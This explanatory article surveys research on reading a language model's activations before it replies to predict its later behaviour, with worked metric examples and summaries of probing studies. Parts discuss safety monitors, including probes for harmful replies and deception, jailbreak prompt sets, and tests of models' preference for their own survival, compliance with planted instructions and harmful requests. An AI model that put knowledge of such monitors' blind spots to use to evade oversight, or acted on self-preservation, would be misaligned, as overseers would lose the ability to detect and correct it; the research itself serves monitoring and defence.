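# How well activations read before a response predict a language model's behavior later in a conversation

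## What is read, when it is read, and what it is meant to predict

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. While it reads a conversation, before it starts its reply, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers and use them to try to predict the kind of reply, such as a refusal, a wrong answer, or instructions that the developer wanted the model to withhold, early enough to act on the prediction. It is much less clear how far ahead such predictions stay accurate. A chat can run to fifty turns, during which the user may change the subject, plead or attack, and a harmful reply may not come until the last turn.

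### From a message to a vector

When a user types "How do I pick the lock on my front door?", software applies a chat template before the model receives the message. The template is a fixed pattern that joins all the messages so far into one string, with markers to show who wrote each. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence. Most templates therefore end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

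A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that Kazei (2026) examined closely in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and each vector has 2,048 numbers. The vectors then pass through the model's 28 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running total is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate.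 An activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer for one token.

A token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, so nothing written later can change them. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains how software uses this to avoid processing the whole conversation again for each new token. For every token, each attention layer produces a key, which later tokens use to find relevant material, and a value, which holds the material itself. The software stores both in a key-value cache. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count 64,000 separate links from earlier positions into the prediction that Llama 3 70B makes at token 101. They also note that the same weights process the user's text and the model's own, so earlier replies shape later activations just as the user's messages do.

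The model's first pass over the prompt, called the prefill, ends at the last prompt token. In the lock example, that token belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model uses that token's final-layer activation to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the first token of the reply, usually by sampling from those probabilities. A pre-generation reading is a copy of the activations from before that pick. Kazei takes it at the last prompt token because the activation there summarizes the whole prompt and is one linear step from the scores for the first reply token. Predictive accuracy depends heavily on which token is read. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) took readings at every token of the questions in a reading-comprehension set. Readings from the first quarter of a question predicted the model's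 eventual answer barely better than chance, and accuracy jumped near the final token.

Some readings that seem to come before the response are taken after it has begun. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four positions: the middle of the prompt, its last token, the first token of the reply, and the average of the reply's first eight tokens. Only the two prompt positions come before the model has written anything. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the gap between a reading taken before the response and the answer is longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) read activations from the closing tokens of the chat template, which in DeepSeek-R1 include the marker that opens the reasoning. The reading therefore precedes both the reasoning and the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized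 Evaluation Awareness* reports that this position, just before the reasoning, was the strongest site in its comparison, though the predictions from it were modest.

Under random sampling, the same text and weights produce the same activations but can produce different replies. A model may refuse in one rollout (one sampled continuation) and comply in the next, so the best possible forecast is a probability. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore define a model's success on a question as the share of correct answers over repeated rollouts, with 50 per question for their smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B.

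The reading can be repeated before each response. When the user writes again, the template adds the new message, the model processes the new tokens, and the prompt has a new last token to read. A conversation of twenty turns has twenty pre-generation readings, each computed from everything both sides have written up to then.

### Probes and directions

A vector of 2,048 numbers is not yet a forecast. The commonest way to get one is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

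s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For example, if an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.5, 1, −2) and b = 0.2, the score is s = w·h + b = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts this score to a probability of 0.31.

To find w and b, researchers run the model on many prompts, save the activation for each, label what happened, and fit the weights to the labels. The labels determine what the probe predicts. Ashok and May base their labels on the model's own later output, such as whether it abstained or kept to a required format. Li and colleagues use judge models, which are language models that label the replies. Overfitting is a constant risk. Kazei had 549 examples of refusals and wrong answers, and a probe with 2,048 weights can fit almost any labeling of so few examples, even a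 random one. Kazei therefore compressed each activation to 16 numbers before fitting, and tested the probe on examples left out of the fit.

Researchers first built probes to find out what information a network holds and where, and later used them to monitor for deception and high-stakes requests (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

The other instrument needs no fitting beyond two averages. Average the activations of the cases that have some property, average those that lack it, and subtract:

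d = μ₊ − μ₋

This difference of means is a direction in activation space. The projection of an activation onto it, h·d/|d|, gives the activation's position along that direction. With the same h and d = (3, 0, 4), the projection is 8/5 = 1.6. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built such a direction from true and false statements. Directions can also represent broader things. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a direction of that name, which runs from role-played characters to the model's usual assistant manner. They read it on reply tokens, not before generation.

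A probe's weights and a difference of means often point in different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain that if a second feature overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid the interference, while the difference of means does not correct for it. Kazei measured an angle of 63° between the two directions for refusals against wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Any claim about "the" refusal direction in a model therefore needs to state how that direction was computed.

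A direction can also be used for steering, which means adding a multiple of d to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behavior changes. Accurate reading does not guarantee successful steering. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports a grid of experiments across model sizes and stages of training in which probes read their target almost perfectly from step 1,000 on, yet steering along the probes' directions had no effect in 43 of the 48 cells and backfired in four. Even where steering works, its effect can be shallow. Kazei's steering made most wrong answers open like refusals, but only about a third became refusals, and forcing the opening words alone achieved the same rate. A reading may still predict behavior well even if it has no causal role.

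### Four targets

In the lockpicking example, a probe could have four different targets. It can learn to detect that the prompt contains a request about lockpicking. It could also be trained to predict whether the user owns the door, but activations are computed from text, so they can reflect ownership only as far as the text reveals it. A third target is whether the next reply will explain how to hold a tension wrench. The fourth is later behavior, such as whether the model will help six turns later, when the user may be asking about the neighbor's alarm system.

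Prompt content, user intent, the next reply and later conduct are four different targets, and only the last two are behavior of the model. A detector of dangerous prompts may be very useful as a filter even if it doesn't predict what the model will do. Li and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which a user asks for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests scores the prompt at 0.998, while a separate probe for harmful replies scores the same prompt at 0.069. The model refuses. Both scores are right about their own targets, but the 0.998 would have been a badly wrong forecast of the reply.

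A detector of harmful requests is easy to mistake for a predictor of harmful replies, because harmful replies usually follow harmful requests. The detector will seem to predict replies fairly well until someone tests it on harmful requests alone.

### Validity at a horizon

A turn is one user message and the reply to it. The score s_t is computed from activations read at turn t, after the user's message and before the reply, and y_t records whether the reply at turn t shows the behavior being predicted. Predictive validity at horizon k is the agreement between s_t and y_{t+k} over a population of conversations. The target is the reply about to begin when k = 0, and the reply five turns later when k = 5, in which case the prediction may not use anything that comes between the reading and that later reply.

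A monitor that takes a new reading before every reply and predicts only that reply works at horizon 0, even on turn 40 of a conversation. Horizons can also be measured in tokens instead of turns. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes to predict the token k positions ahead within a single text. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) forecasts the average activation of the whole coming answer, which is still horizon 0, and leaves longer interactions to future work.

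Beyond horizon 0, the outcome depends on messages the user has not written yet. A validity figure for k = 5 therefore depends on the kind of user as well as on the probe. The same score might predict behavior well when users stay on topic but fail when an attacker adapts. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have frozen a pre-generation score and checked it against the model's behavior many turns later under attack.

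The vocabulary comes from psychological testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call validity predictive when the outcome comes some time after the test, and concurrent when the two come at essentially the same time. Construct validity means that the test measures the attribute it is named for. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The coefficient and a description of the sample are enough to report how well the test predicts sweating, but claiming that it measures *anxiety proneness* requires further evidence, such as scores that correlate with other measures of anxiety but not with social class.

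Naming a probe "harmfulness" or "deception" makes the same extra claim. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious prompts had learned instruction patterns and trigger words, and that simple counts of word sequences did about as well. Such a probe can still predict on data like its training set, but it becomes less reliable when the wording changes. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a counselor forecasting behavior in new situations has to rely on the construct, because nobody has measured the correlation there. Someone who applies a probe to an unfamiliar attack is in the same position.

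### Scoring ten conversations

"Agreement" can mean several things, and the usual scores for it easily differ. In the invented example below, a probe estimates at turn t the probability that the model will break a rule in each conversation. The last two columns show whether the model broke the rule in its reply at turn t and in its reply five turns later.

| Conversation | Forecast at turn t | Broke the rule, k = 0 | Broke the rule, k = 5 |
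|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.80 | yes | no |
| C | 0.60 | no | no |
| D | 0.50 | yes | no |
| E | 0.40 | no | yes |
| F | 0.30 | no | no |
| G | 0.20 | no | no |
| H | 0.15 | no | yes |
| I | 0.10 | no | no |
| J | 0.05 | no | no |

Accuracy figures mean little without the base rate, the share of conversations with the behavior. The base rate is 30% in both columns, so a rule that always answers "no" is right 70% of the time. In Kazei's data, 402 of the 549 cases were wrong answers, so always guessing "wrong" scored 73% without using activations.

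AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Three positives and seven negatives make 21 pairs. At k = 0 the forecast orders all but one of them correctly (D against C), for an AUROC of 0.95. At k = 5 it orders 13 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.62.

R² compares the squared errors of the forecast with those of a constant forecast at the average, here 30% for everyone. It is 0.53 at k = 0 and −0.18 at k = 5. The negative value means that, five turns ahead, predicting 30% every time would give smaller squared errors than using the probe, even though the probe's ranking is still slightly better than chance. He and Jiralerspong compute R² on forecast activations, so a high value there does not show that behavior can be predicted.

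Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The five highest forecasts average 64%, and the behavior followed in 60% of those cases at k = 0 but only 40% at k = 5. The five lowest average 16%, and the behavior followed in 0% of those cases at k = 0 and 20% at k = 5. AUROC cannot detect such errors because it uses only the order of the forecasts. Halving every forecast in the table would leave it at 0.95. Ashok and May build their system around a related requirement. They look for a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on validation data are correct. Below that threshold, the model writes its answer as usual.

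When the behavior is rare, a probe's alarms are less reliable and its measured AUROC is noisier. Suppose a probe catches 90% of violations and falsely flags 10% of harmless conversations. If 30% of conversations contain violations, about 79% of its alarms are real. If 1% do, about 8% are real, even though the AUROC is the same. In Li and colleagues' check on sycophancy, the judges marked two of 200 replies as unsafe. With only two positives, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.5.

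## Probes that predict a single response before it is written

The evidence that activations read before a response can predict a model's behavior is strongest for the response about to begin (horizon 0). Several groups have trained probes that predict properties of that response better than chance, often by a wide margin. The margin depends on the property and on how much text the model writes before that property is determined.

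### Answers that follow an explanation

Ashok and May gave Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions and had it explain its reasoning before answering. In one question, the model had to choose whether osteoclasts deposit bone (A) or resorb it (B). The prompt ended with "Explanation:", and the model wrote two sentences before answering B. Ashok and May recorded the activation at that final colon, in layer 18 of 32, and trained a linear probe to predict from it the letter the model would choose. They did the same for 27 datasets of classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or checking a factual claim.

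Their system returned the probe's guess and skipped the explanation whenever the probe's confidence passed a threshold, which they set by a method called conformal prediction. This cut the number of passes through the model by 65% on average, but by less than 5% on one dataset. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average and fell by 1.3 points in the worst case. It could rise because the probe tended to misjudge the model on questions that the model was getting wrong anyway, so some of its wrong guesses about the model's answer matched the correct option.

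For many of these tasks, though, the answer is a property of the input. Almost any competent model will call a glowing film review positive, so a probe that only detects glowing reviews will predict the model's answer most of the time. Ashok and May compare their probes with random guessing, which doesn't show whether the probes detect the model's upcoming answer or only features of the input.

The refusal result has the same weakness. Ashok and May took malicious and benign prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get around a model's safety training, and instructed the model to refuse the malicious ones. The probe made confident predictions on 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. But because the model had been told to refuse malicious prompts, a probe that only detected malicious prompts could have scored about as well. On two sets of answerable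 and unanswerable questions, where the model had to decide whether to answer, the probe made confident predictions on 44% and 15% of the questions.

Format errors make a cleaner test, because a trivia question gives little hint of whether the model will put its answer in exactly three bullet points, or in the data format JSON with the right fields. JSON errors were hard to predict. The probe made confident predictions in only slightly more than 8% of cases on two of three datasets, and in none on the third. Those predictions were right at least 84% of the time. Predicting whether the model would be unsure of its own answer was harder still, and the probe made confident predictions in only around 4% of cases.

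### Whether the answer will be right

Ashok and May's probes could predict which option the model would choose, but were close to chance at predicting whether the choice would be wrong. Correctness depends on facts outside the model. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can only detect information already in the activations, and that the activations may contain no sign of the mistake when the model has a fact wrong.

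Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had more success with open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare. They recorded activations at the last token of each question in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model then answered at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely next token, and they marked the answer right or wrong. They computed a difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by subtracting the average activation for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. They scored each new question by projecting its activation onto this direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

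They compared the direction with two other predictors: a classifier whose only input is a vector of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, and the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the language model states when asked. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six models. The direction and the text classifier were fit only on TriviaQA, so the other columns show how well they work on new data.

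| Model | Predictor | TriviaQA | Which country a city is in | Simple arithmetic | Math word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question text | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| | Direction | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Question text | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
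| | Direction | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. Some trivia questions are harder than others, and their wording is enough to show it. The evidence for reading activations comes from the other columns, where the text classifier lost much of its accuracy while the direction kept most of it. This suggests that the activations contain information about what the particular model knows. But on arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter model's own stated confidence did better than the direction, and on GSM8K the direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models.

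The direction may measure confidence more than correctness. Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt pressed them for an answer, and these questions had the lowest scores. Questions that models got nearly right had high scores. One was A. A. Milne's birth year, which Mistral 7B gave as 1892 instead of 1882. If the direction tracks confidence, it will miss confident errors, which users would most want to be warned about.

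The direction learned from trivia did not carry over to mathematical reasoning on GSM8K, but a probe trained on math can do much better. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's own successes and failures at math problems, choosing the layer and template token that worked best on validation data. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.84 over three math benchmarks when the model gave a single answer. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.64, and one based on question length reached 0.61. On programming problems, the linear probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91, depending on the model.

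They then used the probes to choose which model should handle each problem. Their pool had five options, among them OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For each problem the router picks the option with the highest value of

p̂ − λc

where p̂ is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, c is the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark the router matched the 92% accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost. On the much harder AIME 2025 competition problems it matched the best option's 93.3% at 37% lower cost. Forecasts can be useful well before they are reliable enough to catch a rare failure, since a wrong choice here only wastes some money or loses one answer.

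Another experiment by the same group used about 4,000 competition problems whose difficulty is known from school students' results. Probes predicted how hard the students had found a problem with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but probes on the same activations predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Noisy labels may explain some of the gap, since GPT-OSS-20B's success rates came from five attempts per problem. Still, the activations before the reply seem to hold more information about the problem than about how the model will do on it.

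### Properties of the whole reply

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether prompt activations, which can predict a single label such as an answer or a grade, also predict features that are spread over the reply or appear late in it. In one task, the model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence that introduces an animal. Given "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable," it introduced a chatty parrot. Before the model writes a word, the probe has to predict which of four classes of animal it will choose. The prompt doesn't name an animal, so the probe can't copy the answer, although a story set at sea presumably makes some animals more likely.

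The five other targets were the length of the reply, the number of steps in a math solution, the option the model chose after an explanation, whether that option was correct, and whether the model was right to agree or disagree with a statement. Dong and colleagues used small neural networks with one hidden layer as probes, on four chat models and their four base models. The probes predicted all six properties better than chance, even when trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task. That includes correctness on multiple-choice questions, which Ashok and May's linear probes had failed to predict. Nonlinear probes and a search over all layers may account for the difference.

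Prompting the models directly did not recover most of this information. When asked to predict the length of their replies, the base models produced estimates that were almost uncorrelated with the real lengths. The chat models' estimates were only slightly better, and far worse than the probes' predictions.

Length is also the property that has been measured most carefully. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the combined activations of all layers at the last prompt token to predict the reply's length in tokens. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on up to seven datasets each. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had a smaller average error than the best constant guess, which is the median length.

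In predicting the length of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to GSM8K problems, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. A regression on the prompt's length and word frequencies was off by 51, so these features account for about half of the probe's improvement. Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because replies to the same problem vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten replies per problem and found that a single reply typically differed from the median of the others by 35 tokens. If 35 tokens is the lowest achievable error, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over guessing the median. These figures exclude replies that hit the maximum length, so they don't show whether the probe can predict runaway replies.

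### Longer replies

All these forecasts are about the next reply, which can be one word or several thousand. Ashok and May found that their probes did very slightly worse when the model wrote more (a correlation of about −0.06). Prompt length made almost no difference.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied how much GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before answering. They sampled five solutions per problem and took the most common answer as the model's answer.

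| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe AUROC | Nonlinear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe became steadily worse as the model became more accurate. The nonlinear probe recovered at high effort, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still present but in a form that a weighted sum can no longer extract. Their other results make this less certain. When the probes predicted the model's success rate on the competition problems, the nonlinear probe's correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.11 as effort increased, while the linear probe's fell only from 0.58 to 0.40. At 92% accuracy there are also few failures, which makes any AUROC less stable.

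The decline may occur because more reasoning leaves more for the model to work out after the reading. Merzouk and colleagues offer some evidence for this from a second probe, which rereads the activations after every new token and estimates how much text remains. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, its estimates were off by an average of 37 tokens over all positions, compared with 44 when they took the forecast from before the reply and subtracted one for each token written. The later activations therefore contain information that the earlier ones lacked, or that a linear probe could not find in them.

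The estimate sometimes changes abruptly. In solutions by another model, Qwen3-4B, the word "Wait" often marks where the model backtracks on a step. The estimate of the remaining length jumped by an average of 73 tokens at 55 such points, while it fell by about one at comparable points elsewhere. The probe may just have learned to give weight to the word itself. But if the jump reflects extra work, a forecast made before the first token did not account for that work.

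Some failures may not be detectable from activations until they start. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports results for probes that run during generation to detect replies that get stuck in a loop. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of such replies, but usually after the loop had begun. On two other models, Apertus and Llama, they detected the loop before it began in more than half of cases. Unlike a probe on the prompt, these probes had access to part of the reply.

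### Forecasting the answer's activations

Every probe described so far needs labels for the behavior it predicts, and these are hard to collect when the behavior is rare. He and Jiralerspong first use networks they call context-answer metamodels to forecast the model's activations while it writes the answer, which requires no labels. They then apply an ordinary behavior probe to the forecast.

The procedure for their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has four steps:

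1. The model reads a prompt, and they record the activations at layer 18 for every token. Each activation has 4,096 numbers.
2. They divide the prompt into 32 stretches of roughly equal length and average the activations within each. The metamodel learns which stretches deserve more weight and combines them into one vector. (The simplest version skips this and uses only the last prompt token.)
3. The model writes four different answers to the prompt. For each one, they average the layer-18 activations over all T of its tokens:

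   A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T

4. They train the metamodel to predict A from the prompt's vector.

They trained on 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept 3,000 others for testing.

Two of the metamodels are point forecasters that output a single vector, the expected value of A. One is linear and the other is a neural network with 134 million parameters. The other two metamodels forecast a distribution because the four answers differ. The Gaussian metamodel centers a bell-shaped distribution on the neural network's point forecast and estimates its width. The flow metamodel starts from random noise and moves it in 32 small steps to a plausible value of A, and each new draw of noise gives another possible value.

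With 500,000 training prompts, the point forecasts predicted the average answer activation with an R² of 0.78 for the linear metamodel and 0.87 for the neural network. The linear version did better on small training sets, but it stopped improving much sooner as the training set grew. The Gaussian metamodel also predicted which prompts would produce varied answers. Its predicted spread had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the observed spread, although it was about 50% too large.

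A harder test used WeirdChat, a catalog of 2,660 prompts documenting unexpected behavior by AI models, which the research organization Transluce found by automated search and published in July 2026. The neural network had not been trained on any of these prompts, and its R² was 0.73. In 53% of cases, its forecast was closer to the real answers for that prompt than to those for any of the other 2,659. The spread forecasts worsened more, overestimating the real spread by nearly a factor of two.

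He and Jiralerspong separately tested whether the forecast activations predict behavior. They had the model answer every WeirdChat prompt four times, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna labeled all 10,640 answers. The labels fell into four groups: safety failures, self-harm or eating disorders, deception or false claims of ability, and any of the target behaviors. They trained a linear probe on the activations of real answers, then gave it forecast activations for 532 held-out prompts. They had retrained the metamodels for this test with some WeirdChat prompts included.

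They compared the neural network's forecasts with a probe that predicts the behavior directly from the prompt's activations. They tried several linear and nonlinear versions of this probe and kept whichever did best on validation data. The neural network's forecasts beat it in all four groups, though only narrowly in some, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of how many alarms are false when a behavior is rare. Forecasting a whole distribution was not consistently better than forecasting the average.

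The forecast is computed from the prompt's activations, so it can't contain any information that the direct probe lacked. It probably helps because the metamodel had more training data. The direct probe was trained on 1,596 labeled prompts, while the metamodel also learned how prompts lead to answers from half a million ordinary conversations. Both methods give the same score to all four answers to a prompt, so neither can predict which of them will go wrong. The labels also come from a judge model, with little checking by humans.

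He and Jiralerspong found that metamodels could forecast a model's answer activations nearly as well from another model's activations as from its own. Using activations from Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, to forecast those of Qwen3.5-9B gave an R² of 0.81 with 100,000 training prompts, compared with 0.86 using Qwen3.5's own activations. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85. Most of what the metamodel forecasts must therefore be predictable from any model's activations on the prompt. This probably includes topic, language and format, since most models answer a request for a Spanish recipe with a recipe in Spanish. The smaller part that requires the model's own activations may matter more for predicting where its behavior differs from that of other models, but the transfer test didn't measure behavior.

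### Why information about later text is there

Language models are trained to predict the next token, yet probes find traces of much later words in their activations. Attention explains much of this. When a model predicts the fiftieth token of a reply, it uses keys and values from all earlier tokens, and training adjusts the weights that produced them to reduce errors in that prediction. Over many examples, this favors activations that help with the fiftieth token, even if they don't help with the first. Information about later text can also be a side effect of predicting the next token. For example, recognizing that a text is a recipe helps a model predict both the next word and later ones. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work that calls the first mechanism pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs.

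Sometimes a distinction that matters later does not affect the next token. Suppose a machine prints A and then B in one hidden state, and A and then C in another. Predicting the second symbol requires keeping track of the state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether language models do this, using long sequences from 40 random processes of this general kind. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Linear probes recovered belief states from the activations better than the next-token probabilities alone would allow. The advantage was larger for processes where theory predicts a larger one, and vanished for one where the next-token probabilities already determine the belief state.

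A probe may read information that the model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* tests for this with rhyming couplets. The model receives a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and has to write a second line that rhymes, such as one ending in "night". The last token of the prompt is the line break, and the rhyming word comes about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes that predict the token eight positions ahead do no better than guessing from word frequencies. At the line break of a couplet they do far better, and in the largest models of three families (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3) they can clearly read the rhyme there.

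To test whether the models use the rhyme information at the line break, the experimenters replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because they used only five pairs of prompts. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those models kept attending to the rhyme word itself, "fright", and replacing the activation at that word did change the rhyme. Attention from the line break to the rhyme word would be enough to leave a readable copy at the line break, even if no later step uses it.

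A probe can predict the reply well from such a copy because both the copy and the reply come from the prompt. The prediction is accurate only while the two match. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activation at the line break would change the probe's prediction but not the rhyme the model writes.

Delay can also keep a model from using information it has. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) compares a task in which a model must apply a pattern from its context immediately with one in which it must do so later. The model represented the pattern about equally well in both tasks, according to probing measures, but performed worse on the delayed one.

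Probes can read the length of a reply from activations, and this information also seems to affect the output. When Merzouk and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it solved GSM8K problems, its solutions became longer, and subtracting the direction made them shorter. They tried this on one model and one dataset, and chose the layer after testing three.

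## Resampling studies of how much is undecided at the first token

Because a model samples its replies, some errors in forecasting them come from chance, and a better probe would not remove them. Researchers can measure the share of errors due to chance by sampling many replies to the same prompt.

### The best possible score

Let p be the probability that the model shows some behavior in its reply to a given prompt, and let q be the forecast. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the behavior occurs and q² if it doesn't, so on average it is

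p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the forecast equals the true probability, but p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast. The average squared error over many cases is called the Brier score, and its lowest possible value is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts.

Suppose a model never shows the behavior on half the prompts, always shows it on a quarter, and shows it half the time on the remaining quarter. A perfect forecaster knows these probabilities but not how each sampled reply will turn out. Its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Its accuracy is 87.5%, because it is right on three quarters of the prompts and on half of the rest. A third of the positive cases and a fifth of the negative ones come from the uncertain prompts, so one in 15 positive-negative pairs is a tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 1 − 1/30, or about 0.97. Always forecasting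 the base rate of 37.5% would give a Brier score of 0.234, so the highest possible R² is 0.73.

A probe with 85% accuracy on these prompts would have almost no room to improve. The limit depends on the prompts. If every prompt had p = 0.5, no forecaster could beat an AUROC of 0.5. At temperature 0, p is always 0 or 1, so sampling sets no limit. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, so sampling can't explain their direction's errors.

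The limit also loosens as the model writes, because each token settles part of what was undecided. Suppose half of all replies begin with a sentence after which the behavior has a probability of 0.7, and half with one after which it has a probability of 0.4. Before the reply, p is 0.55 and the lowest possible squared error is 0.2475. After the first sentence, the lowest possible error averages 0.225. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the updated probability. A probe that reads one sentence into the reply can therefore beat one that reads before it, just because less of the outcome is still random. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty added by the user's later messages.

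### How many samples it takes

Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by counting outcomes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this at each token of a reply by resampling the rest of the text from that point. In GPT-3.5, it found single tokens after which the model's confidence in a final answer went from low to high.

Small samples can make such jumps look more common than they are. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, repeated the procedure on 100 multiple-choice questions with two models of 8 billion parameters. They sampled 200 continuations for each likely next token, or at each sentence for the reasoning model, and generated 1.77 billion tokens in total. With 200 samples, the shares of the different answers mostly stayed flat or drifted slowly, with sharp changes at a few points. Most of the fluctuation in smaller samples was noise,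 which shrank with the square root of the sample size. For a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.035 with 200.

Ten samples also tend to understate how much is undecided. A behavior with a 5% probability is absent from all ten replies about 60% of the time. The variance estimate p(1 − p), calculated from the observed share, is on average a tenth too low, and multiplying it by 10/9 corrects this.

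### Behavior that is still open during reasoning

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, applied resampling to behavior instead of factual answers. They gave four open reasoning models (8 to 32 billion parameters) six tests with two possible outcomes each. Three were multiple-choice tests of the model's preference for a quick reward, for wealth and for its own survival. The other three let the model write freely and tested whether it would comply with a harmful request, follow an instruction planted in its input, or side with a user whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong.

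Ten replies sampled for each prompt at temperature 1 disagreed on 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was inconsistent on most prompts in every test. These shares show that chance matters, but they don't determine the best possible score, because they count a prompt with one deviating reply in ten the same as an even split. The best Brier score would be 0.08 if 88% of prompts had p = 0.1 and the rest were certain, but 0.22 if the 88% had p = 0.5.

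Agreement among all ten replies is not enough to conclude, as Kortukov and colleagues do, that the model has effectively decided before it starts reasoning. A model that multiplies long numbers reliably gives the same product every time, but it may have to work through the steps to get it. The prompt then determines the answer, but the activations at the prompt's last token may not contain it.

To find where in a reply the outcome settles, Kortukov and colleagues cut each reply after every sentence and sampled at least ten new endings from each cut. In one example, the model complied with a harmful request in 70% of continuations when its reply began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". This is weak evidence that the wording affects compliance. With ten continuations per opening, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. With 30, the number listed for this model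 in an appendix, it is about 2.4, but the researchers picked the example from a large number of replies.

They then trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the activation at the end of each sentence. The estimates were typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice tests and by 0.1 to 0.2 on the others. The probes picked the more likely behavior 64% to 91% of the time, with accuracy above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test.

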